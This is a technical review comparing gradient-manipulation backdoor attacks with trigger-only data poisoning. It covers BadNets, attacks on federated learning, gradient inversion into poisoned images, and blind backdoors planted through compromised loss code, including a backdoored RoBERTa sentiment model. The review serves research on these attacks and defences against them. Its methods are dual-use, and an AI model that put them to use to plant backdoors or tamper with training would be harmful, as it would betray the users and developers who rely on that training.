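# Gradient-manipulation backdoor attacks on neural networks and how they compare with trigger-only data poisoning

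## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can interfere with training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour of a neural network that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker such as a pixel pattern or a phrase. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a classifier recognised American traffic signs about as well as one trained without a backdoor, but labelled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

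In trigger-only poisoning, the attacker plants a backdoor solely by putting examples that contain the trigger into the training data. In gradient manipulation, the attacker changes the gradients that update the network during training, either directly or by altering the loss used to compute them. In a post-training parameter attack, the attacker edits the network's weights after training has finished.

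Backdoors differ from adversarial examples and availability poisoning, which are both better known. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation that fools a network nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious software. Availability poisoning corrupts the training data so that the network gets worse at everything. Ordinary performance figures usually reveal this damage, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), but a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged.

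### One step of training

An image classifier is a function F_θ that takes an image x, as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The parameters θ are the network's weights and biases, and there may be millions of them. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds biases and applies a simple non-linear function φ. The output of layer i is therefore a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). A last layer turns the result into probabilities. Sending an image through all the layers is called the forward pass.

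The training program then compares the output with the image's label y. The loss L measures how far apart they are. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Next comes backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus and finds, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient, ∇L. It points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the program moves the parameters a little the other way:

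θ ← θ − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times to find parameters that make the total loss on the training set small. The rule does not depend on where an image came from or whether its label is correct.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images that already belong to the attacker's target class from the attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the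 whole test set. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate network without a backdoor would score about 10% when averaged this way, because it would classify the target-class images correctly.

### BadNets and trigger-only poisoning

Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which their ordinary network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. A second version used a small pattern of pixels. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label they wanted, and added them to the training set. They then trained the same architecture on the enlarged set.

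For all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the ordinary network, and the attack success rate was above 99.9%. In a harder variant, the network was trained to read each triggered digit as the next one up, so it had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the ordinary network, and its error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Raising their share made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean images.

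The update rule explains why this happens. For the logarithmic loss above, the gradient for the weight from neuron j in the last hidden layer to class k is (p_k − y_k)a_j, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and a_j is the neuron's activity. A step therefore strengthens the connections from active neurons to the labelled class and leaves the connections of inactive neurons unchanged. Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer "5" when the trigger is present, and a neuron is active only on images with the trigger. Every training image that activates this neuron is labelled 5, so every step that changes its connection to class 5 strengthens it. A neuron that responds to the strokes of a 7 is active on sevens with and without the trigger, and the two groups move its connections in opposite directions, so the trigger ends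 up determining the network's answer.

Trigger neurons like the one assumed in this sketch do form in backdoored networks. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was present.

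The traffic-sign dataset held 8,612 images, and the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop was much larger than the drop in the average, and a user who checked each class might well have noticed it.

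Later researchers treat BadNets as the original data-only attack; Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, call it the first "poison-only" attack. But the 2017 paper assumed a more powerful attacker, a company or person to whom the user had handed over the training and who could change anything in it. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged. In their last experiment, where a victim retrains a network trained on American signs to recognize Swedish ones, they also edited finished weights. Multiplying the inputs to the trigger neurons by 20 cut accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3%. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a strictly data-only attacker, who can change a fraction of the training examples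 and their labels but cannot change the training process or the final model. A dishonest data curator or crowdworker fits this description.

Even this attacker works through gradients. Guo and colleagues write the objective of training on poisoned data as two sums, one over the benign examples and one over the poisoned ones, with the same loss function in both. The update then splits in the same way:

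θ ← θ − η(∇L_benign + ∇L_poisoned)

The second term plants the backdoor, but it is still a correct gradient of the agreed loss on the data in the training set. Anyone who reruns the step on the same data with code that has not been tampered with should get the same update, apart from rounding. Gradient manipulation also steers the network through gradients, but they are not the correct gradients of the agreed loss on the training data. The attacker may add a malicious objective to the loss, as in blind backdoor attacks, or replace the gradient with numbers that do not come from the data at all.

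### Points at which an attacker can interfere

Hou and colleagues, and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *TED++*, sort attacks by what the attacker controls. A poison-only attacker can change only the training data. A training-controlled attacker can also change the training process, and a model-controlled attacker directly modifies the parameters or the architecture. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, give a more detailed breakdown, following the whole route from raw data to running program and noting where researchers have inserted a backdoor. The table below combines the two.

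| Point of interference | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can do without | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some training examples and, in many attacks, their labels | Knowledge of the architecture and training routine | Poison-only |
| Order of the data | The sampler that feeds examples to the training program | Any change to the examples themselves | Training-controlled |
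| Loss code | The code that computes the loss | Knowledge of the training data | Training-controlled |
| Gradients or updates | The program that computes updates, or one participant's messages in shared training | In shared training, the other participants' data | Training-controlled; some surveys differ |
| Finished weights | The stored parameters | Any part in training and, in some methods, the original data | Model-controlled |
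| Architecture | The design of the network | Control of the weights that training later produces | Model-controlled |

An attacker who cannot change labels has to rely on clean-label poisoning, in which the altered images keep their true class. NIST reports that this typically takes more poisoned examples. Changing labels can make the attack easier to detect, because an image with a visible trigger and the wrong label is often easy to spot, according to *Sleeper Agent* (2021). The architectural backdoor that Clifford and colleagues describe survives retraining but cannot produce a specific output of the attacker's choice. They also identify a later point of entry, the compiler that translates a finished network into machine code.

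In every row, someone must also get the trigger into an input once the network is in use. NIST accordingly lists control of test data, as well as training data, among the requirements of a backdoor attack. Its taxonomy also separates what an attacker controls from what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture and the training settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about them, and grey-box attackers fall in between. This distinction matters for any ranking of attacks by "access", because an attacker who tampers with loss code needs a strong form of control but very little knowledge.

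The surveys agree on the data row but disagree about much of the rest. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only two categories, data poisoning and "training controllable" attacks. It defines the second as attacks in which the attacker controls both the training process and the training data, and it lists blind backdoors there. But Clifford and colleagues describe the blind attack as working through a malicious loss function with no knowledge of the data, so the category overstates what this attacker needs.

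Attacks on federated learning are also classified inconsistently. In federated learning, several parties keep their data private and send model updates or gradients to a server, which combines them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe that a malicious participant has complete control over its own examples, labels and updates but sees only a small part of the training data. Wu and colleagues treat attacks by such participants as a special case of control over training. Abbasi and colleagues class them as modification of parameters, along with tampering with released model files, and NIST likewise counts malicious updates as control of the model. It seems more useful to group attacks by what the attacker interferes with. Training access is control over some part of the training process other than the data, such as its code or the updates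 sent to it, so every federated participant has it.

### Three uses of the word "gradient"

Much confusion about these attacks arises because nearly every method in the field, including most defences, uses gradients somewhere. Gradient manipulation means that ∇L in the update rule differs from what untampered code would have computed.

An attacker can also use gradients beforehand, to design poisoned data. This is gradient matching: choosing or altering training examples so that their gradient resembles one the attacker wants. Suppose L_adv is a loss that is small when the network does what the attacker hopes for, and g is the gradient that the poisoned examples produce. After one honest step,

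L_adv(θ − ηg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η g·∇L_adv(θ)

for a small η. If g and ∇L_adv point in roughly the same direction, their product is positive and the honest step lowers the attacker's loss as a side effect. Goldblum and colleagues credit this objective to Geiping and colleagues' *Witches' Brew* (2020), which used it to make a network misclassify particular chosen images without any trigger. *Sleeper Agent* extends the approach to triggers. Its attacker does the calculations on surrogate models, stand-ins for a victim network whose architecture and training routine may be unknown. However heavy the mathematics, an attack of this sort reaches the victim only as data. It needs no training access, and the victim's own code computes every gradient correctly.

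Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x instead of the weights θ. With the weights fixed, this gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel. Defenders use it for trigger inversion, which means searching a trained model for a small input change that makes it assign many inputs to one class. NIST names Neural Cleanse as the first such method. Attackers can also use these gradients to design triggers, and NIST cites an audio attack that optimised its trigger jointly with the target model. Searching for a trigger this way does not alter any training step.

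### The claim about access and detection

Many consider trigger-only poisoning the better option for an attacker. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) comes close to this view in its review of earlier attacks: those that depend on control over training or over the release of a model "may leave detectable traces", while poisoning attacks are "stealthy and flexible". One reason for this view is that far more people can contribute to a dataset than can edit a company's training code. Another is that an auditor could, at least in principle, find an update that does not follow from the data.

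The claim to be tested has two parts, that gradient manipulation needs more access than trigger-only poisoning and that it is easier to detect. Either could be true without the other, and there are reasons to doubt both. Participants in federated learning routinely send updates, so manipulating those updates may require no extra access. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes poisoning as the attack with less direct influence on the model, and cites work in which poisoning left separable signatures in the network's learned representations. When the attacker is the trainer, as Guo and colleagues set out, the defender receives only a finished model and never sees the data or the updates, so an irregular gradient may leave nothing to examine.

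## What theory says: gradients an attacker can send and gradients that data can produce

An attacker who sends gradients can send any list of numbers of the right length. For a network with d parameters, this means any vector in ℝᵈ, the set of all lists of d numbers. An attacker who supplies data has fewer options, because the victim's own code computes the gradient. If P is the set of inputs and labels that the training program accepts, one example can only produce a gradient from the set

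G(θ) = { ∇L(F_θ(x), y) : (x, y) in P }

Everything in G(θ) is also in ℝᵈ, so a gradient attacker can imitate any data attacker. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek et al., 2024) points out that a participant in federated learning only has to train on poisoned data and send the result. It is much less obvious whether a data attacker can imitate a gradient attacker.

### An example with two weights

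Logistic regression is a classifier with no hidden layers and one weight for each input number. Take inputs x with two numbers, and the labels 1 and −1. The model gives label 1 the probability σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training uses the logarithmic loss described earlier. For an example labelled 1, the gradient is

∇L = −(1 − σ(θ·x)) x

At θ = (0, 0) the model gives both labels a probability of one half, so the gradient is −0.5x.

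Suppose the attacker wants the gradient (−0.2, 0.6). A gradient attacker sends those two numbers. A data attacker solves −0.5x = (−0.2, 0.6), finds x = (0.4, −1.2), and submits this input with the label 1. The victim's code then computes that gradient.

Real inputs usually have a limited range, as pixel values do. If the program accepts only numbers between −1 and 1, the data attacker cannot submit −1.2 and can produce only gradients whose two numbers both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The closest such gradient to (−0.2, 0.6) is (−0.2, 0.5), which comes from x = (0.4, −1). More examples do not help if the program averages their gradients, because the average also lies within that range. But if the program adds the gradients, two copies of the input (0.2, −0.6) produce (−0.2, 0.6), because each contributes (−0.1, 0.3).

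Starting at θ = (0, 0) makes the attacker's task unusually easy. At θ = (1, 0), no inputs, however large, can produce the gradient (−0.5, 0). An input (s, 0) labelled 1 has the gradient (−s/(1 + e^s), 0). Its first component reaches a minimum of about −0.28 at s ≈ 1.28, then moves back towards zero because the model classifies larger inputs with high confidence and little loss. The same calculation for any θ shows that θ·g is never below about −0.28 when g is the gradient of one example or an average of several, a limit that does not apply to an attacker who sends gradients directly.

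### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some systems a data attacker can nevertheless reach the same final model. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything.) They studied personalised federated learning, in which every participant n has a private dataset D_n and ends up with a local model θ_n of its own. A global model ρ on the server ties the local models together. Training minimises

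Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

Here L_n measures how badly a local model fits its owner's data, and R penalises the local model's distance from the global model. A typical penalty is R = λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², where λ sets the strength. In each round the server sends out the global model ρ. Each participant updates its local model θ_n and returns the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θ_n) for the penalty above. The server adds up these gradients and takes a step in the opposite direction, which moves ρ towards the local models.

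The theorem also relies on a guarantee from learning theory. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner gets close to the right answer with high probability, given enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues use a local version, PAC*, where the asterisk means that they set complexity aside. Suppose an honest participant labels its examples according to its preferred model. Under local PAC*, for any ε and δ above zero and any data from the other participants, enough honest examples will bring the participant's local model within ε of the preferred one with probability at least 1 − δ.

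The theorem assumes that the system has this guarantee and uses a constant learning rate. Every loss L_n must be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The penalty must be the squared distance, the plain distance or a smoothed version of the plain distance. The gradient attack must also converge, meaning that the vectors the attacker sends approach a limit. Under these assumptions, for any target model t and any data held by the other participants, a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to t if and only if, for every ε above zero, some dataset brings the trained global model within ε of t.

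The proof converts the gradient attack into data in two steps. Let g be the limit of the attacker's gradients once the global model has settled at t. The attacker first looks for a fixed local model m that would produce g honestly. For the squared penalty, this means solving 2λ(t − m) = g, so

m = t − g/(2λ)

The attacker then generates many random inputs, labels them with m, and submits them as its own data. The PAC* guarantee ensures that the system learns a local model close to m. Honest code therefore computes a gradient close to g, and the global model settles close to t. The attacker can choose m because of the same guarantee that lets honest participants get the models they want.

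A one-parameter example shows why the attacker has to exaggerate. Let λ = 1 and t = 3, and suppose the other participants' gradients at 3 add up to 4, which pulls the global model down. To hold the model at 3, the attacker must contribute a gradient of −4, so it labels its data as if the right value were m = 3 + 4/2 = 5. If there were ten times as many other participants with the same average gradient, m would have to be 23.

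For the squared penalty and smooth convex losses, Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved that a suitable gradient attack always exists when the learning rate is small enough. In their counter-gradient attack, the participant works out the others' combined gradient from how the global model moved in the previous round, then sends the vector that would cancel that gradient and move the model to the target. The attack requires only the target, the learning rates and the two latest global models, all of which an ordinary participant may have.

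The target model can, mathematically, contain a backdoor. For example, a linear digit classifier would have one if a large weight connected a normally dark corner pixel to class 5. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead tested a target model that had no trigger and misclassified every digit. It classified each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on up to 9, which it classified as a 0.

The attacker faced ten honest participants with 6,000 MNIST images each. With the squared penalty, the counter-gradient attack brought the global model to the target. Farhadkhani and colleagues then replaced the gradients with data, and 2,000 poisoned examples, equal to 3.3% of the honest total, were enough to make the global model produce the attacker's labels. They needed so few because they chose inputs for which m gave all ten digits roughly equal probability, and labels near these decision boundaries carry the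 most information about the model. They also labeled each input with a probability for every digit instead of a single digit. They acknowledge that this is unusual, but an attacker could approximate it by submitting the same image many times with different labels.

Deep networks generally fail the condition from which Farhadkhani and colleagues derive the PAC* guarantee. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places along with all their connections, the parameters change but the network computes the same function, so the data don't determine a single best set of parameters. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if the earlier layers stay frozen. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, but their attacker submitted the vectors that feed into the last layer. An attacker who could submit only images would have to find ones that produce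 those vectors. Belgoumri and colleagues describe the theorem as a way to turn "any" model poisoning attack into data poisoning, which is broader than what Farhadkhani and colleagues proved.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

For deep networks trained from start to finish, the best evidence is experimental. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compared gradient attacks with data poisoning on CIFAR-10. The attacker in that study aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy (availability poisoning), without a trigger or backdoor.

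Bouaziz and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to data poisoning. Researchers usually let a gradient attacker respond to the current state of the model at every step, but make a data attacker prepare all its poison in advance, which could explain some of the apparent weakness of data poisoning. In their own comparison, both attackers saw the current weights at each step and then added to the batch. The gradient attacker added gradients and the data attacker added images, and these made up between 1% and 48% of the total. Both attackers knew the update rule but could not see the honest examples in the batch, so they estimated those examples' gradients using a separate sample from the same distribution.

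They tested three malicious gradients:

- Gradient ascent turns the average gradient of the batch around, so that the step increases the loss.
- The orthogonal gradient puts the average at right angles to the honest one, which should stall training.
- "Little is Enough", an older attack on federated learning, sends μ − zσ, where μ is the average honest gradient, σ is the standard deviation of each of its components and z is a number chosen by the attacker. Because honest gradients vary anyway, a vector like this can look like one of them.

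To turn these vectors into data, Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs private training images from the gradients they produced. The attacker starts with arbitrary images, computes their gradient, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring this gradient closer to the malicious one. For Little is Enough, it minimises

‖g_p − (μ − zσ)‖²

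where g_p is the average gradient of the poisoned images. After each adjustment it clips the pixels back into the permitted range, just as −1.2 became −1 in the logistic regression example.

In privacy research, some image always matches the gradient, because the gradient was computed from a real image. A malicious gradient doesn't come from an image, so there may be no image that matches it. A single CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the gradient of the main network in the experiments has 1.6 million, one for each parameter.

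The images still did serious damage when the network was trained with plain gradient descent. At 1% poison, images built from the Little is Enough gradient made training diverge in three runs out of four, even though all had valid pixel values. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to chance accuracy, about 10% with ten classes. At the same share, images built from the other two malicious gradients only slowed training slightly.

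The results were very different with Adam, an update rule that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Without an attack, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after four passes through the training data. The table gives the best validation accuracy under each attack, with the number of passes needed to reach it in brackets where Bouaziz and colleagues report it.

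| Malicious gradient | Sent directly, 1% of batch | As images, 1% of batch | Sent directly, 20% of batch | As images, 20% of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 66.4% (5) | 10.0% | 61.2% (34) |
| Orthogonal gradient | 9.9% | 66.4% (5) | 10.1% | 62.5% (17) |
| Little is Enough | 10.2% | 66.3% (6) | 10.2% | 62.1% (22) |

Sending gradients directly destroyed the network at either share of poison, while the poisoned images lowered its accuracy by at most six percentage points and slowed training. The attacks were also weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real photographs. A small vision transformer, a different kind of image network, did collapse when trained with Adam on images built from the gradient-ascent and orthogonal attacks, but only at higher shares of poison.

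Equal opportunities also gave this data attacker much more access than a dishonest data curator usually has. A participant in federated learning may well see the current model in every round, but in ordinary training an outsider who contributes to a dataset cannot see the weights change or add new images to each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call their set-up impractical for now and leave attackers who can act only once, or who must guess the weights, to future work.

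### Cost, speed and visibility

A data attacker may be able to reach a model in principle and still need an unrealistic amount of poison. In ordinary training, where one model learns from all the data, training comes to rest where the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel. Suppose a share p of the examples is poisoned, and let c be θ·g for the average clean gradient g at the parameters the attacker wants. If c is positive, the clean data pulls these parameters back towards zero. In logistic regression, poisoned examples can contribute no less than about −0.28 each to the same product, so the two can cancel only if

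p ≥ c/(c + 0.28)

The attacker needs at least 26% of the data if c is 0.1 and at least half if c is 0.28, whatever inputs it chooses. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) develops this idea as "model poisoning reachability" and derives a minimum share of poisoned data that any attack needs to produce a given set of parameters. A gradient attacker can avoid this limit by sending a larger vector if the server does not restrict the vector's length.

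Attackers can sometimes make poisoned examples look less unusual by using more of them. In linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single poisoned example is enough to set the global model. But its input has to grow in proportion to the number of participants N, and its label in proportion to N², so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can keep the inputs at an ordinary size by submitting on the order of N² examples instead. There was a similar tradeoff with the digits, where the 2,000 poisoned images contained pixel values outside the normal range. Farhadkhani and colleagues concede that these images were easy to detect. With all pixels in range, the attack took about 100,000 images, even though the attacker now faced only two honest participants.

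The theorem also does not cover how long training takes. In the poisoning experiment on digits, training approached the attacker's solution slowly, so Farhadkhani and colleagues started it near the point where they expected it to end. This is a fair way to check where the minimum lies, but a real victim's training would start somewhere else and might stop long before getting there. Bouaziz and colleagues needed a lot of computation to make the poison, because the attacker had to solve a new optimisation problem at every training step, and this kept them to small models and datasets. Stopping training early limited the damage in their experiments.

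Farhadkhani and colleagues think gradient attacks are more likely to arouse suspicion, because a data attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did the expected calculations. Where there is no agreed right answer, as in content moderation, it can also insist that its labels are sincere. They did not test this claim. In their model, the server automatically rejects only vectors that no local model could produce, and with the squared penalty a local model could produce any vector. With the plain distance, no honest gradient is longer than λ, so the server can enforce that limit. When it did, the counter-gradient attack failed on MNIST.

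Poisoned data can also leave traces in the gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicted that poison meant to ruin accuracy would produce large gradients pointing directly against the clean ones. Bouaziz and colleagues' results with Multi-Krum, a defence that discards gradients far from the rest, fit this prediction for gradient ascent but not for Little is Enough. At a 5% share of poison, Multi-Krum let through about 0.02% of the images built from gradient ascent and 91% of those built from Little is Enough, which then drastically reduced accuracy. Little is Enough also got past the defence when sent directly as gradients, and cut the best validation accuracy to 15%. A defender who sees only gradients cannot know whether an image produced them. To tell an attacker who poisons data from one who sends gradients, the defender also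 needs the examples, so that it can inspect them and recompute the gradient.

Even then, differences among honest participants can hide an attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues used their theorem to extend an older impossibility result to data poisoning. If F of N participants are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model will be closer to the average of the honest participants' preferred models than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those models. With one attacker among eleven participants, this limit is a tenth of that largest distance.

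These limits matter less for backdoors than for the attacks in either set of experiments. A backdoor attacker does not need specific parameters or a specific gradient at each step, because many different networks can contain the same backdoor. Also, if no clean image contains the trigger, the clean loss does not depend on how the network responds to it, so a few poisoned examples can determine that response without outweighing the clean ones. Gu and colleagues backdoored a digit classifier with fixed poison, without trying to match a gradient.

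## Experiments that alter the loss or the gradient inside one training run

When an organisation trains a network on its own machines, it receives no gradients from outside, so an attacker who wants to change the gradients has to tamper with the training program. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) does this by modifying the code that computes the loss. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the code running or the finished network.

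Training programs often include code from open-source projects and commercial vendors, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker has secretly changed some of it. The attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but not the actual training examples or settings such as the learning rate. The attacker needs to know something about the data because a trigger made of white pixels, for example, would not work on photographs of the Arctic.

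Surveys rank code-poisoning attackers as weak because they know little. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call code poisoning the attack with the weakest assumptions and potentially the most victims, since many projects may use the same code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, list it as a black-box attack. However, once the victim runs the malicious code, it handles the network and every batch of private data.

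### How the compromised loss works

Ordinary loss code receives a batch of labelled examples and returns their loss, L_main. The compromised code also makes copies of examples in the batch, adds the trigger to them and gives them the attacker's labels. It runs the network on these copies, computes their loss L_backdoor with the usual loss function, and returns

L_blind = α₀L_main + α₁L_backdoor

The weights α₀ and α₁ are never negative and add up to 1. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave the rest of the program alone. Backpropagation computes the gradient of whatever loss it receives, and the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the update rule, takes its usual step:

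θ ← θ − η(α₀∇L_main + α₁∇L_backdoor)

The malicious code can compute gradients for its own use but has no access to the optimiser, so it can only change the update through the loss.

This update has the same two parts as the update in trigger-only poisoning. Belluomini (2022) replicated the attack in a master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks*, and concluded that the attack still depends heavily on data poisoning, which the code carries out during training. But a victim who inspects the dataset will find no triggered examples. The attack can also rebalance the two parts at every step, whereas someone who poisons a dataset has to choose the number of triggered examples in advance.

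The blind attacker needs this flexibility. The two tasks require different answers on images that differ only in the trigger. If α₁ is too small, the network may not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network may do badly at its main task. The right value depends on the network and the data. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot measure the results or change the code after the victim installs it.

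### Choosing the weights

The malicious code chooses the weights with the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a method for training one network on several tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used an implementation by Sener and Koltun (2018), who adapted the method to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. It computes the gradient of each task separately and finds the weights that minimise

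‖α₀g_main + α₁g_backdoor‖²

where g_main and g_backdoor are the two gradients. As the weights vary, the combined gradient moves along the straight line between g_main and g_backdoor. The algorithm picks the point on this line that is closest to zero.

Take a network with two parameters, and suppose that g_main = (1, 0) and g_backdoor = (−0.5, 1). The two tasks conflict over the first parameter, because the main task needs it to go down and the backdoor needs it to go up. If the main task has weight α and the backdoor 1 − α, the combined gradient is

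(1.5α − 0.5, 1 − α)

and its squared length is 3.25α² − 3.5α + 1.25. This is smallest at α = 3.5/6.5 = 7/13, so the backdoor gets 6/13 and the combined gradient is (4/13, 6/13).

The effect of a small step on each loss depends on the dot product of the combined gradient and that loss's own gradient. This is 4/13 for the main task and −0.5 × 4/13 + 6/13 = 4/13 for the backdoor. Because the two products are positive and equal, a small step opposite the combined gradient lowers both losses at the same rate.

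*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes MGDA's search for the smallest combined gradient in an equivalent way that is easier to interpret. Among all directions up to a fixed length, MGDA finds the one that gives the least improved task the largest improvement. In the example, moving away from the equal rates would help one task at the expense of the other. When the point closest to zero is an endpoint of the line between the two gradients, one task gets all the weight, but the same step improves the other task at least as fast.

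With fixed weights, a step can lower one loss while raising the other. If the main task has a weight of 0.8 and the backdoor 0.2, the combined gradient in the example is (0.7, 0.2), and a step against it raises the backdoor loss. Reversing the weights raises the main loss instead. Equal weights lower both losses here, but if the backdoor gradient were ten times as long, the combined gradient would be (−2, 5) and the step would raise the main loss. MGDA would then give the main task a weight of 65/68, and both losses would fall.

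Sener and Koltun cite a proof by Désidéri that the algorithm either finds a direction that lowers every loss or returns zero. Zero means that some weighted combination of the gradients cancels out, so no direction lowers all the losses, at least to a first approximation. For the blind attack, this result covers only a small step along the combined gradient and the losses on the current batch, so it does not guarantee a good finished network. With Adam, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used in several experiments, the step may also differ somewhat in direction from the combined gradient.

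### Results on images and text

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four main tasks. In the table, the number before each arrow is for a network without a backdoor, and the number after it is for the backdoored network.

| Main task | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
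| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Pattern of nine pixels | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Physical object | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Two pixel patterns | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | Single pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

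ImageNet contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and is much larger and more varied than the digit and traffic-sign datasets that Gu and colleagues used. The backdoored networks classified any image containing the trigger as a hen. In the run from scratch, the code began the attack only after the loss had fallen below 2, near the end of training. The other ImageNet runs started from an already trained network and continued for five passes through the data. The physical object was a toy Android figure, which the code imitated during training with green and yellow rectangles. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then took photographs in a zoo to test it.

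In the number-reading task, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. The backdoor had two triggers: one made the network add the digits, and the other made it multiply them. For an image of 73, the network would answer 73 without a trigger, 10 with the first trigger and 21 with the second. The network therefore learned two extra tasks that use the whole image, whereas a simple backdoor only has to connect a trigger to one class.

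The face-counting network had a backdoor that identified four particular people. This attack was the least successful, at 62%, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider that high for such a difficult task with so few photographs of the four. It was also less blind than the others, because the malicious code had to identify who was in each training photograph to compute the backdoor loss, using either information stored with the image or its own face classifier.

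For the film reviews, they fine-tuned an 82-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 reviews labelled positive or negative. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director known for terrible films. During training, the code replaced part of a review with his name and labelled the result positive. The network without a backdoor already gave the attacker's answer 53% of the time, about what one would expect with two possible answers. Any reviewer who mentions Ed Wood will activate this backdoor unknowingly, so nobody has to tamper with the input.

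### Does MGDA improve the attack?

To find out how much the changing weights helped, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated the number-reading experiment with a fixed weight of 0.33 for each of its three losses.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Success at adding | Success at multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 9.59% | 0.99% |
| Fixed weights | 94.48% | 93.13% | 94.03% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.17% | 95.47% |

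The network without a backdoor scores nearly 10% at adding because it represents a single digit such as 7 as 07, so its answer of 7 is also the correct sum of 0 and 7.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say MGDA improves clean accuracy by at least 3%, but their figures show a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Even this may overstate the benefit, since they report only one set of fixed weights, and an attacker who controls the run could search for better ones. They also don't report variation across repeated runs, so the backdoored network's lead of 0.28 points over the network without a backdoor may be due to chance.

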